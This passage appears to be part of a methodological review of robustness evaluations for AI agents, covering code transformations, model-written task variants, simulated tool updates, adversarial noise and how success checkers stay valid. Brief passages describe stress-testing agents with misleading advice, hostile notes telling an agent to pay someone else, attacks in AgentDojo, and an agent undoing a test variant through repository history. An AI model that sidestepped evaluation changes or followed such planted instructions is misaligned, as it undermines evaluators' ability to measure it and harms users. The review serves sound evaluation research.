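D'Oro and colleagues give conflicting numbers for how many runs each configuration had. If each had 20, Claude's shifts would be somewhat larger than chance can explain, but if each had only one or three, chance could account for all of them.

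They describe their protocol as 20 runs per sampled configuration. When discussing cost, they give a total of 7,740 runs per model, or 387 scenarios times 20. That total allows only one configuration per scenario, which leaves no pairs to compare. In an appendix on their simulations, they report about 19,500 configurations over the three models with three runs each.

Even three runs per configuration may be an overestimate. D'Oro and colleagues report that about 68 percent of those configurations had a success rate of 0 and about 32 percent had a rate of 100 percent. Almost none therefore had one or two successes out of three, which is odd for agents that behave differently from run to run. One run per configuration would produce exactly this pattern, and one run for each of 20 configurations per scenario would also explain the total of 7,740.

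The same appendix attributes most of the variation between configurations to chance differences between runs, and estimates the real spread at about 0.05, compared with about 0.19 observed. D'Oro and colleagues may have reduced the noise in the shifts by pooling runs across the other factors, as they did for a related set of curves. But they don't report how large the shifts would be between two batches of runs on the same configuration. Without that control, the averages can't show that themes or starting screens affect these agents. The replay result doesn't depend on this analysis, since a fall from 45.7 to 6.9 percent is far too large to be noise.

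### Rewriting code without changing its behavior

Software repositories suit programmatic changes because the evaluator has all the source code and the tests already serve as the checker. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) wrote 14 transformations that change how code looks but not what it does. (The study is also listed as *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*.) One negates a condition and swaps its two branches. Others rename local variables or insert code that never runs. Two add useless code containing a name or phrase from the bug report, so that an agent searching for that text finds the wrong place.

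For each variant, a program picks 3 of the 14 transformations and applies them in random places. It always transforms the files that the agent must edit to fix the bug and never changes the test files, so the checker stays the same.

Mahmud and colleagues checked the transformations by applying each one wherever possible in three projects and running nearly 43,000 tests. Every test gave the same result as before the change. Tests cover only part of what a program does, so this doesn't prove that behavior is unchanged, but few other kinds of variant have passed such a demanding check.

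Writing rules this safe is hard. Changing a + b to b + a is harmless for numbers, but for text it turns "ab" into "ba". Even a method that is never called can affect a program that inspects its own structure. A large repository has thousands of places to change, so even rare exceptions will probably occur in it. Mahmud and colleagues therefore skip a place whenever their code can't establish that the change is safe.

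The study tested four models, each in two scaffolds (the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work). The 54 tasks came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, so there were 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Each agent attempted every original task 20 times and also attempted 20 variants of each task, once per variant.

Success fell in 13 of the 16 combinations, and the fall was statistically significant in 6. If there were no real effect, about one of the 16 would be significant by chance. The largest average drop was 6.7 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in the simpler scaffold on SWE-bench Pro, and three tasks accounted for about two thirds of it. Most drops were much smaller.

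The results for single tasks are too noisy to show which ones are fragile. Of 432 comparisons, each for one agent on one task, only 14 were significant. A 5 percent error rate could produce about 22 false positives, although the intervals used here produce fewer when success rates are close to 0 or 100 percent. The largest of the significant differences was an improvement of 55 points. The ranking of models is also unstable. Qwen 3.6 lost 0.2 points on SWE-bench Verified in one scaffold and 5.5 points in the other.

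The changes had a clearer effect on effort. On SWE-bench Verified, successful runs cost 4.0 to 22.9 percent more on the changed code in all eight combinations, an increase that a count of solved tasks would not show.

Running each variant only once weakens DigiWorld's per-factor results, but it was a sensible choice because Mahmud and colleagues wanted the average success over all variants. With R runs in total and K runs per variant, the variance of that average is (Kσ² + ν)/R, where σ² is the variance of the true success rate across variants and ν is the average variance between runs of the same variant. This is smallest at K = 1, because a run on a new variant samples the differences between variants as well as the agent's randomness, while a repeated run samples only the latter. An evaluator who wants to know whether one particular variant is harder needs repeated runs.

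### Environments that evaluators can't edit

The evidence so far comes from software that the researchers could change. They built the apps in OpenApps and DigiWorld themselves, and they can edit the code in a repository directly. But an evaluator can't load a new customer database into a bank's app or rewrite its screens. D'Oro and colleagues criticize WorkArena because it depends on remote ServiceNow systems, which evaluators can't reset to an exact earlier state.

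Defenders can reply that wrappers need much less access. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* introduces a wrapper that sits between an agent and any tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It injects faults on a seeded, reproducible schedule and doesn't need the tools' source code. The same technique could rename fields or reformat responses.

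This reply works for agents that call functions, but it doesn't help much with agents that operate a screen, where evaluators may be able to change only the device, its resolution or its system-wide settings. A wrapper also can't safely invent data. If it adds a false contact to a search result, the contact must also appear when the agent opens its profile or tries to pay it, and soon the wrapper has to simulate the whole app.

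Building copies of apps avoids the access problem, but results from the copies may not carry over to real apps. OpenApps has simple apps and tasks of a few steps, and Ullrich and colleagues acknowledge that these don't represent the complexity of real work. For example, an agent might react differently to a dark theme in a commercial calendar than in one built for a benchmark.

### Changes that users never meet

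Some programmatic changes, such as putting "not not" in front of a condition or setting a company's calendar in Brush Script, are artificial and rare in practice. A drop in score on such variants may be weak evidence of how an agent performs in ordinary use.

Agents can also notice that something is wrong. In one of Mahmud and colleagues' runs, an agent looked through the repository's history, saw that the latest commit had added the odd code, and restored the earlier version, so the run tested whether the agent could undo the variant. Agents often did this when variants had too many decoys, so the researchers limited each decoy transformation to ten files.

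Realistic changes may be harder to undo. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) takes patterns from existing repositories and applies them to other code. Agents were much less able to identify and remove these changes than fixed transformations such as loop unrolling. But the added realism came from using coding agents, instead of fixed code, to extract and apply the patterns.

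Evaluators can also give a fixed program values that are common in real use. Ullrich and colleagues tested agents on adding items to a to-do list, using popular web fonts, color palettes and languages. GPT-4o succeeded every time when it received a text description of the screen as well as the image. UI-TARS also succeeded every time, except with the font Roboto, where its success rate fell to 33 percent. The experiment was small and this result needs repeating, but agents will certainly encounter Roboto in real use.

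Artificial changes are also a reasonable stress test for developers worried about attacks. Mahmud and colleagues chose theirs at random, without looking for ones that hurt the agent, and argue that a deliberate attacker could only do more damage. The resulting code is odd, though, so it is a poor sample for predicting how an agent will do on next month's repositories.

### Factors that interact

Changing one factor at a time can hide effects that appear only in combination. In OpenApps, at a screen resolution of 1920 × 1080, UI-TARS succeeded in 69 percent of runs in the unchanged version and 6 percent in the dark theme. At 1280 × 720, the rates were 63 and 61 percent. An evaluator who tested the theme at only one resolution would conclude either that it is harmless or that dark themes should always be avoided.

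An evaluator has to test all four combinations of theme and resolution and compare the drops to find this interaction. The theme lowers the score by 63 points at the higher resolution and by 2 at the lower one, so the interaction is 61 points. But the number of combinations grows quickly. The 14 code transformations have 91 possible pairs and 364 possible groups of three.

A program can draw combinations of changes at random, as D'Oro and colleagues and Mahmud and colleagues do. This gives a fair estimate of average performance over the whole range, including interactions. But a failure after three transformations is harder to explain than a failure after one, because any of the three, or all of them together, could be the cause. A practical approach is to sample widely to find failures and then undo one change at a time, with repeated runs, to find the cause.

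Neither step helps with factors that nobody has coded. Fixed code is especially limited in how it can vary what the user says. It can swap in a synonym or add a typo, but it can't reword the request to pay Alice the way a hurried friend or a confused customer would phrase it.

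## The case for rewriting by language models

A language model can turn "Send 50 dollars to Alice" into "Hey, can you sort Alice out for dinner? It was 50" and write a dozen more versions in different voices. It can also write an outdated payment policy alongside the current one, invent an earlier conversation about the dinner, or add scheduled payments to the payment tool's code. Filling in a parameter can't make these changes, because each needs new text that fits the text around it.

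A language model can also vary benchmarks that weren't designed for it. It reads the existing instruction, documents and tool descriptions and edits a copy. *XYEval* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) added misleading advice from the user to tasks from six existing benchmarks, which range from bug fixes and customer service to exam questions. Models wrote the advice for five of the six. For an evaluator who has a finished benchmark and no help from its authors, no other method can change as much of what the agent reads.

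### Twelve variants of each task

Xu and colleagues divide what an agent reads into four parts: the user's request, the procedures to follow, the earlier conversation, and the descriptions of the tools. Each variant changes one part by leaving out something the agent needs, adding something irrelevant, or introducing an error, which gives 12 combinations of part and change.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro first reads a task, then picks a part to change and a type of change that suit it. But every task in the experiments received all 12 combinations, so this step can't have excluded unsuitable ones.

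A model then writes the edit, guided by demonstrations for that combination. The prompt gives the model a role, such as the hurried user or the tool maintainer, and a list of permitted tricks. To make a request redundant, the model adds at least 300 words of plausible backstory. To make a tool description incorrect, it might misspell a field or state the wrong numbering convention. It must not replace an amount, date or name with a different one, and it must avoid words like "fake" that would reveal the edit. The model returns only the new text, and ordinary code inserts it into a copy of the task.

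If the edit removes information, the evaluation may need to change as well. In one task, the agent must calculate how much value an acquisition adds. The buyer's shares trade at 17.1 times earnings, and it pays 4.5 times earnings for a target that earns $466 million, so the value added is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or $5,871.6 million. The variant deletes the 17.1 from notes in the earlier conversation. The correct answer stays the same, but Xu and colleagues add a rule that the agent must ask for the missing number, which a simulated user then supplies. The agent in their example didn't ask, and instead multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported the purchase price.

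That rule could cause errors, because the 17.1 also appears twice in a slide deck that the agent can open, and an agent that finds it there has no need to ask. It is unclear how such an agent would be scored, because Xu and colleagues also say that the benchmark's own grader scores both versions, which would make the question optional.

In the last step, a model that took no part in writing the edit compares it with the original. It checks that only the chosen part changed, that the goal is the same and can still be reached, and that the task still runs. If any check fails, the process discards the edit and generates another.

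### What ten models lost

Xu and colleagues used 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks across many software applications. Ten models attempted each original and each of its 12 variants once, so each model made 300 attempts at variants per benchmark. The average losses mentioned earlier were 21.8 percent on APEX-Agents and 26.4 percent on Toolathlon. The table shows six of the ten models, with the relative loss in brackets.

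| Model | APEX-Agents, original to changed | Toolathlon, original to changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 to 80.6 (5.7%) | 34.0 to 29.7 (12.6%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 to 68.2 (15.8%) | 32.0 to 28.3 (11.6%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 to 80.3 (4.4%) | 32.0 to 24.1 (24.7%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 to 47.0 (46.6%) | 28.0 to 21.4 (23.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 to 39.0 (2.5%) | 32.0 to 23.0 (28.1%) |
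| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 to 54.1 (15.5%) | 16.0 to 8.3 (48.1%) |

All ten models scored lower on the variants than on the original tasks in both benchmarks. If the edits had no effect, scores would rise about as often as they fell, so 20 falls out of 20 are good evidence that the variants are harder to pass.

The size of any one model's loss is much less certain, because each model attempted the originals only once and a single task is worth 4 points. On Toolathlon, Hunyuan-3-High solved 4 of the 25 originals. If two of those successes were lucky, its 48.1 percent loss disappears. Kimi-K3 looks like the most robust model on APEX-Agents, but it scored only 40.0 on the originals, where its predecessor Kimi-K2.6 scored 68.0. If that low score came from an unlucky run, it could hide a real loss. GPT-5.6-Sol's score of 34.0 on Toolathlon isn't possible for one run of 25 pass-or-fail tasks, where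 the nearest possible scores are 32 and 36.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the largest loss on APEX-Agents, and it is also the hardest to believe. The model's score fell by 41 points over 300 variants, which is equivalent to about 123 lost successes. But Xu and colleagues collected every case in which this model passed the original and failed the variant, and they found only 10 on APEX-Agents. They found 20 on Toolathlon, which matches the scores there. APEX-Agents gives partial credit, so many partial losses could explain the difference between 123 and 10. However, the model scored 88.0 on the originals, exactly what 22 full successes out of 25 would give, so partial credit may be rare. Without this model, the average loss on APEX-Agents would be 18.2 percent.

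Those 30 cases still show how the agents failed. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and no agent in any of the 30 suspected that someone had altered its input. The most common first mistake was to accept a corrupted value and carry it through to the answer.

The study covers 25 of Toolathlon's 79 tasks, those for which the original and all 12 variants finished within the computing budget. The loss over the whole benchmark could be larger, because an edit that sends an agent into a long loop makes its task more likely to be excluded. It could also be smaller, if the tasks that finished were the ones on which agents gave up quickly. The subset supports comparisons between originals and variants, but the 26.4 percent loss can't be generalized to all of Toolathlon.

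DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the changes and was also tested on them. A model might handle its own changes better than others do, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's loss of 4.4 percent on APEX-Agents is among the smallest. On Toolathlon, however, four of the other nine models lost a smaller share, and its close relative DeepSeek-V4-Flash has the largest loss on APEX-Agents. The results therefore don't show an advantage, but ruling one out would require a second set of variants written by a model from another company.

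The invented conversations are another weakness. APEX-Agents tasks have no conversation history, so the model makes one up and puts the mistake into it. All 12 variants of a task are compared with a single run of the original. A variant of this kind may therefore differ from the original in having a conversation as well as in containing the mistake, in which case the two aren't a matched pair.

### Small edits to tool descriptions

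Xu and colleagues compared how edits of different sizes to the tool list affected one model, Hunyuan-3-High. The smallest edit rewrites a tool's description, for example to claim that a file reader opens only certain file types. The largest removes the tool. The last column converts each drop into a number of tasks.

| Edit, from smallest to largest | Variants | Drop in success | Net tasks lost |
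|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a description | 19 | 21.1 points | 4 |
| Remove a permitted value | 6 | 16.7 points | 1 |
| Add a tool that doesn't exist | 23 | 4.3 points | 1 |
| Remove a tool | 19 | 5.3 points | 1 |

Their explanation is that a false description produces no error message. An agent that calls a missing tool gets an error and tries something else, but one that believes a false description has no reason to look further. This is plausible, and false descriptions resemble the silent faults that caused agents to fail in the tests of tool failures.

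The comparison is weak evidence, though. Xu and colleagues call it descriptive because the groups differ in size and contain different tasks. It also rests on only seven lost tasks. If rewriting a description and removing a tool were equally harmful, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 would still occur about a third of the time. Still, the table gives reason not to assume that a larger edit does more damage.

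### Imitating software updates

A model can rewrite tools as well as their descriptions. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *MCPEvol-Bench* for 123 MCP servers, programs that each offer an agent a set of tools through the Model Context Protocol. Developers update such servers constantly, so an agent that worked last month may encounter different tools today.

Liu and colleagues studied the real version histories of 515 servers, with 9,273 published versions, and found that 54.6 percent of the tools in a server's first version had changed or disappeared by the latest one. Running agents on the old versions would be the most realistic test, but many no longer work because other software they depend on has changed. So the researchers sorted the changes into 18 patterns and condensed these into 11 editing operations. Four operations add, replace, remove or reorganize whole tools, four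 change a tool's parameters, and three rewrite only descriptions.

Claude Opus 4.5 then acted as the developer. In each round, it chose one operation for each server and wrote the new code, with instructions to preserve what the tools could already do. The code had to pass a syntax check and run as a server. Another model, DeepSeek-Chat, wrote test cases for the edited tool. Agents attempted the same 201 tasks with the original servers and with the versions produced after three and five rounds.

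A language model can write variants that no fixed rule for renaming fields would produce. In one update, which a real developer could easily release, a tool that finds train tickets gained two optional parameters, a minimum and a maximum price. Any call that worked before still worked, and the task needed no extra step. But GPT-5.4 set both new parameters to zero, found no trains, and kept making similar calls. Its score for the task fell from 10 to 4.

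DeepSeek-Chat also judged the results, scoring how much of the task the agent completed on a scale from 1 to 10. After five rounds, GPT-5.4's score fell 13.7 percent, from 7.23 to 6.24, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell 14.4 percent, from 7.22 to 6.18. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell only 5.3 percent. Some weak models' scores did not fall, but those models had completed little to begin with.

Before the updates, models filtered the tasks for solvability and usefulness, and people then reviewed them. Three experts also ranked the agents' attempts at each task, and their rankings agreed fairly well with the judge's, with average correlations of 0.73 to 0.85. Both checks are useful, but Liu and colleagues report no human review of the edited servers. DeepSeek-Chat wrote the tasks, tested the new tools and graded the agents, so a flaw in that one model could affect every stage.

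### Do the imitated updates match real ones?

Liu and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that imitated updates resemble real ones. For the first, they converted each code change into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measured how similar the lists were. With one embedding model, StarCoder2, the similarity was 0.53 between imitated and real updates, 0.45 between consecutive real updates, and 0.30 between updates to randomly paired servers.

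Imitations probably score as more similar to real updates than real updates do to one another because the measure is sensitive to subject matter. The random pairs come from different servers, so a change to a weather tool may be compared with a change to a database tool. Two changes to the same weather tool share names and vocabulary even if one is a typical update and the other is something no developer would do.

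The prompts give a reason to doubt that the model's changes resemble real updates, which are often small. The prompt for choosing an operation includes the instruction to "make maximum functional/contextual changes", and the prompt for writing the code specifies "extensive" modifications. The operations cover the kinds of change that developers make, but a fair imitation would also match how often developers make each kind and how large the changes are.

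The other piece of evidence comes from 50 old server versions that still run. On 86 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with the current servers and 6.63 with the old ones, a drop of 12.3 percent, similar to the drop after imitated updates. But because the agents did worse with the older tools, this comparison can't show that updates harm them.

Both results have a simpler explanation. A model wrote the tasks for the current tools, and Liu and colleagues kept only tasks that passed a trial run with those tools, so the tasks are likely to fit any other set of tools, older or newer, less well. To test whether this or fragility explains the results, they could write a second set of tasks for the updated servers and run both sets on both versions. If agents did equally well whenever tasks and tools matched, the updates wouldn't have made the tools harder to use.

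The results for single operations have a similar problem. A server can undergo several operations, and Liu and colleagues divide the change in score equally among them, so a harmless operation that often accompanies a harmful one will look harmful too. By this method, adding a tool seemed to lower the score by 0.96 points and rewriting a tool's description by 0.81, while removing parameters made almost no difference.

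### Separating the facts from the user's guess

When a model replaces part of a text, the evaluator has to know what else was in that part. Wu and colleagues faced this problem with SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are bug reports by real users. Many reports contain the user's own theory, such as "I think the data might be missing in this file". If the evaluator adds a false theory at the end, the agent reads two conflicting theories from the same person. It might then fail because of the contradiction and not because it believed the false theory.

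Gemini 3.1 Pro split each report into the facts, such as the error message and the steps that cause it, and the user's guess. It had to copy the original words wherever possible. Of the 500 reports, 298 contained a guess. Another model, which had seen the correct fix, then wrote a misleading guess to replace each of these. The table gives the share of bugs that each of two agents fixed.

| Bug report | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
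|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.2% | 78.0% |
| Split, then put back together | 76.6% | 77.2% |
| Guess replaced with a misleading one | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Misleading guess added to the original | 68.8% | 72.4% |

The second row is the most valuable part of the design because it measures the effect of splitting and rejoining alone, which is less than one point. The further drop of 7.8 or 6.4 points therefore comes from the new guess. Replacing a guess could also lower scores by removing a correct hint, but scores fall by a similar amount in the last row, which keeps every original hint. Running both versions showed that the conflict between two guesses barely mattered in this case.

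Xu and colleagues have no comparable control. To add an error to a user's request, their model rewrites the whole request in a hurried person's words. The variant differs from the original in wording as well as in the error, so some of the loss may come from the wording. A second version in the same voice but without the error would separate the two effects.

*XYEval* also tests some models with material they wrote themselves. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, each Gemini model received bad advice it had written, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 received bad advice written by Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 46.7 percent of its score and Claude lost 9.1 percent. Claude may generally be the most resistant model, as Wu and colleagues find, but these results aren't directly comparable because the advice differed. A model might be unusually likely to follow bad advice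 written in its own style.

### Noise chosen for the damage it does

The edits described so far follow a description of what should change. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead searched for the instructions that lead a model to write the most harmful edits. They started from logs of real conversations between users and agents. There they found users who made vague or contradictory requests, gave irrelevant details, changed the topic, or asked questions to probe what the agent could do. They also found tools that failed or returned results with missing fields, wrong facts, misleading content or clutter.

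A language model adds this noise to existing tasks, following a prompt that tells it how to write the noise. Wang and colleagues look for the prompt that lowers the score of a reference agent, such as OpenAI's o3, as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. They then use that same prompt for every agent they test, so that no agent faces noise tailored to its own weaknesses.

Wang and colleagues tested 24 models, with four attempts per task. On τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark with a simulated user, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 81 to 72 percent with noisy requests and to 61 percent with noisy tools. Models from different families showed the same pattern, typically losing about 10 percent from user noise and 20 to 30 percent from tool noise. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often guess what a muddled request means but can't guess what a broken tool would have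 returned.

A language model is a sensible choice for writing wrong but believable search results, since random characters would be easy to spot. Timeouts and missing fields don't need one, because a wrapper can produce them with fixed code. Contradictory requests, the most harmful kind of user noise in the study, may not belong in a robustness test. If a user asks the agent to send Alice 50 dollars and later says 60, a checker that still expects 50 could be wrong.

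The search for harmful noise can also make undetected violations of the solvability condition more common. Suppose 2 in 100 edits make a task impossible and the test for solvability misses them. Those edits lower the agent's score more than any others, so the search will favor the prompts that produce them, and a small rate of undetected errors can become a large one. The whole method depends on the solvability test, but the main text of *AgentNoiseBench* states the condition without a procedure for testing it.

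### When a second model approves a changed task

The main objection to rewriting is that the model may change the task without anyone noticing, and that a similar model then approves the result. For example, the message "Can you sort Alice out for dinner? It was 50" doesn't make clear whether 50 was her share or the whole bill. The model that wrote it had access to the original task, which was to send Alice 50 dollars, and a reviewing model that also sees the original will probably read the message the same way. The agent sees only the message, and if it splits the bill and sends 25, the evaluator counts a failure of robustness.

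Xu and colleagues give an example of such a change. To illustrate an incorrect user request in a coding task, they change the target branch from "main" to "release". An agent that follows the new request would put its work on a different branch from the one originally requested. Their own reviewing prompt would rule out this edit because it changes which result is correct. The example may not match any variant in the experiments, but if people can overlook the problem in a table of examples, a model can overlook it among hundreds of variants.

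Such errors cause false losses. If a share q of the variants is impossible to pass, even an agent that isn't fragile will lose about 100q percent of its score. Suppose the writing model spoils 10 percent of its candidates, and the reviewer accepts 90 percent of the good ones. If the reviewer catches 80 percent of the spoiled candidates, 2.4 percent of the accepted variants will be spoiled. If it tends to miss the same errors as the writing model and catches only 30 percent, the spoiled share rises to 8 percent, and many readers would mistake a loss of that size for a finding about agents.

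Defenders have a good reply that doesn't rely on a reviewer. All ten agents in the study by Xu and colleagues faced the same variants, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol kept about 95 percent of their original scores on APEX-Agents. They couldn't have done that if a fifth of the variants had been impossible, so spoiled tasks probably explain only a small part of the 40 percent losses of the weakest models there. The argument is weaker on Toolathlon, where every model lost at least 11.6 percent. It also has a gap, because an agent can pass a spoiled variant by ignoring the edit, for instance by putting the work into "main" as it usually does.

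Wu and colleagues tested solvability in another way, by telling the agent which piece of advice was false and having it try again. On Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.4 percent on the originals, 36.0 percent with the bad advice, and 65.2 percent with the bad advice and the warning, so the tasks were clearly still solvable. However, the warning can make a task easier than the original. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the same model scored 46.8 percent on the originals and 52.3 percent with the warning, presumably because knowing one wrong approach helps to find the right one. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.7 Flash recovered only about 2 of the 8 points it had lost when given the warning, which leaves some doubt about whether those variants are all solvable.

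Evaluators can also give the reviewing model less to check. Xu and colleagues ask it to confirm that the unedited parts are byte-for-byte identical, which a file comparison can establish with certainty. Code can also check that every amount, date and name in the original still appears in the rewritten version. The model then only has to judge whether the meaning survived. To do so, it should first read the new version alone and write down what would count as success, and only then compare its answer with the original. It might then notice that "It was 50" has two readings.

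Even with these measures, the finished variants need a human audit. Xu and colleagues don't report the reviewing model, the acceptance rate or any human check of the edits. An audit needn't be large. If people examine 100 randomly chosen variants and find none that changed the task, the true share of changed tasks is probably below 3 percent. For APEX-Agents, that would be a third of the 300 variants.

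## Whether success checkers stay correct

A drop in score on variants is evidence about an agent only if the checkers are correct. A variant's checker must accept every outcome that meets the variant's goal and reject every other outcome. For the payment to Alice, a checker that requires one particular order of tool calls would reject some correct transfers, and one that tests only for a transfer of 50 dollars would accept a payment to Bob.

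### Recompute, translate or leave alone

If a change alters the goal, the checker needs a new expected result. After "Send 200 dollars to Bob", the database should contain one new transfer of 200 dollars to Bob, and the user's balance should be 100 dollars instead of 250. A template derives these values from its parameters and the starting balance. A language model can rewrite the request more freely, for instance as "Send Alice her share of the 90-dollar dinner". Someone then has to work out the expected result, which may depend on data the request doesn't mention, such as how many people ate.

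If a change keeps the goal but alters how the app stores its data, the checker has to convert between the old format and the new one. Suppose a program renames the database column "recipient" to "payee" and stores amounts in cents. When the agent correctly pays Alice, the new row has "Alice Moreno" under "payee" and 5,000 under "amount". The original checker fails the agent because it looks for "Alice Moreno" under "recipient" and 50 under "amount".

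When a variant changes how an app stores its data, the original checker can still work if the code first converts the data back to its original form. If f converts an original state into its changed form and v is the original checker, the new checker is v′(x, y) = v(f⁻¹(x), f⁻¹(y)), where x and y are the changed app's states before and after the run. This requires that the code can reverse f for everything the checker reads. For example, if the changed app stores only first names, transfers to Alice Moreno and Alice S. leave identical records, and no checker can distinguish them.

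A success checker can stay as it is if a variant changes neither the goal nor the form in which data is stored. Rewordings and dark themes meet this condition. So does a wrapper that renames a field only for the agent, because the new name never reaches the database. Renaming the field in the database itself can break the checker.

If a checker compares the whole final state with a stored copy, any data that a program adds to the app must also be in the copy. For example, if the program adds 40 contacts to the app, every run fails unless the program also adds them to the copy. A checker that lists the differences between the start and the end of the run doesn't have this problem.

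### Showing that the goal is unchanged

Evaluators who leave the checker unchanged assume that the variant has the same goal as the original task. Xu and colleagues assume this for every edit except those that remove information, and rely on a model's review to confirm it.

Before any agent runs, a program can test whether an edit to structured data leaves the success checker correct. In *What Counts as the Same Task?* (Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues, 2026), the evaluator writes a contract for each task. For paying an invoice, the contract protects the amount, the currency and the link between the invoice and the payee, and it permits edits only to a note field. A variant is valid if it is well-formed, contains only permitted edits, keeps the protected facts and acceptable outcomes, and can still be completed. The contract therefore allows a hostile note that tells the agent to pay someone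 else, since the right payee hasn't changed, but it doesn't allow an edit that replaces the payee on the invoice.

A method that takes less effort is to accept a variant if an embedding model rates its text as close enough to the original. Shahriyar and colleagues tested this with four embedding models, setting each threshold to pass 95 percent of the harmless edits in a development set. The thresholds let through 75 to 100 percent of the edits that changed the task and rejected 24 to 45 percent of the valid hostile notes. Adding a note changes more text than replacing one name, so it moves the embedding further.

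These errors also changed the conclusion about an agent. With one such threshold, a Mistral model seemed to fall for an attack in all 64 test tasks, but a valid variant had fooled it in only 26. For the same reason, a similarity filter would probably miss a rewording that changes "fifty" to "fifteen". A contract would catch a changed amount in a record, but it can't check the meaning of a freely worded sentence.

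### Four faults and the drops they produce

A faulty variant can be impossible to complete or already solved at the start, and a faulty checker can reject correct results or accept wrong ones. Suppose an agent truly succeeds on 60 percent of both the originals and the variants, so there is no real drop. The table shows the effect of each fault on its own if it affects 10 percent of the variants.

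| Fault | Payment example | Measured score on variants | False finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | The balance is only 30 dollars | 54% | Drop of 6 points |
| Task already solved | An old transfer satisfies the checker | 64% | Gain of 4 points |
| Correct result rejected | The checker still looks for "recipient" | 54% | Drop of 6 points |
| Wrong result accepted | The checker ignores who got the money | 64% | Gain of 4 points |

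Impossible tasks and rejected successes lower an agent's score and make it look fragile, while the other two faults raise the score and hide fragility. A set of variants can contain both kinds of error, and they may cancel out in the average, so a believable average score doesn't show that the checkers work.

The size of the error also depends on the agent. If 10 percent of the tasks were impossible, an agent with a 90 percent success rate would lose 9 points and one with a 30 percent rate would lose 3. If 10 percent were already solved, they would gain 1 and 7 points respectively. In both cases the stronger agent would look more fragile in percentage points, even though neither is fragile.

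The calculation changes when the original and its variants share a faulty checker. Let s be the share of correct results that the checker accepts, and a the share of wrong results that it accepts. An agent with a true success rate of C on the original then has a measured score of sC + a(1 − C). If s and a are the same for the variants, where the agent's true success rate is P, the measured drop is (s − a)(C − P). With s = 0.95 and a = 0.10, a true drop of 20 points is measured as 17. Unlike a fault in the variants alone, a fault that affects both equally can't create a drop, though it can shrink one.

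### Four tests before any agent runs

The evaluator should first run the checker on the untouched starting state, as DigiWorld's triviality check does. The checker must reject this state. If it doesn't, the task is already solved or the checker accepts too much. The evaluator should then run the checker on the reference solution, which it must accept. This shows that the task is possible and that the checker accepts at least one correct result.

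The next step is to test the checker on near misses, all of which it must reject. If the task is to pay Alice 50 dollars, these include paying Bob 50 dollars, paying Alice 15 dollars, paying Alice twice, and filling in the payment without sending it. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of web tasks, uses partly filled forms and unsaved edits as near misses. In *ComponentBench* (2026), each task definition lists the wrong states to reject.

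Finally, a checker must accept different correct solutions. An agent might open Alice's contact page instead of searching for her, or look through old transfers before paying. For tasks with several valid routes, *MobilePA-Bench* (2026) compares the change in the database with the intended change, regardless of the route, and rejects unrelated writes.

A program can run the first two tests on every variant with little compute. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used a reversed form of them. A language model edited the unit tests of SWE-bench tasks to contradict the instruction, so any solution that followed the instruction should fail. The researchers then tried the original fix and an empty patch on each variant. At least one of the two passed in 8.8 percent of the variants with one altered expected value and in 3.4 percent of those with an added contradictory test,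 and the researchers removed these variants. The true error rates may be higher, because other solutions might also have passed.

Near misses take more work, but templates supply many of them automatically. For example, the reference solution for "Send 50 dollars to Bob" is a near miss for "Send 50 dollars to Alice". Abrich tested 118 pairs of tasks that differed in a single parameter, and the checkers rejected the other task's solution every time.

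An evaluator can check whether these tests are thorough enough by deliberately breaking the checker, for example by deleting the condition on the recipient. If every test still gives the same result, none of them depended on that condition. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 1,410 such changes to the checkers of 222 tasks, and their test cases detected all of them.

### When the reference solution breaks

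A stored action sequence can fail on a valid variant. For example, if a program renames "recipient" to "payee", a stored payment call that still uses "recipient" will fail.

Shahriyar and colleagues measured how often this misleads. They built models of 16 tasks, each with a usual route and an approved backup route, and made six versions of each. The models were small enough for a program to search every possible route. The table shows in how many tasks the stored solution worked and in how many the version was a valid test of the original task.

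| Version of the 16 tasks | Stored solution works | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 16 |
| Harmless note added | 16 | 16 |
| Usual route disabled | 0 | 16 |
| Usual route renamed | 0 | 16 |
| Both routes disabled | 0 | 0 |
| Accepted outcomes expanded | 16 | 0 |

An evaluator who kept only the versions in which the stored solution worked would discard 32 of the 64 valid ones. A third of the 48 versions they kept would no longer test the original task.

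A broken reference solution can also indicate that the task itself has changed. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, Shahriyar and colleagues allowed edits to the identifier of a Slack channel that the task depended on, and the reference solution then failed in 40 of 132 cases. Adapting the solution to the new channel would have hidden this change. The evaluator should therefore confirm that the goal is the same before repairing the solution.

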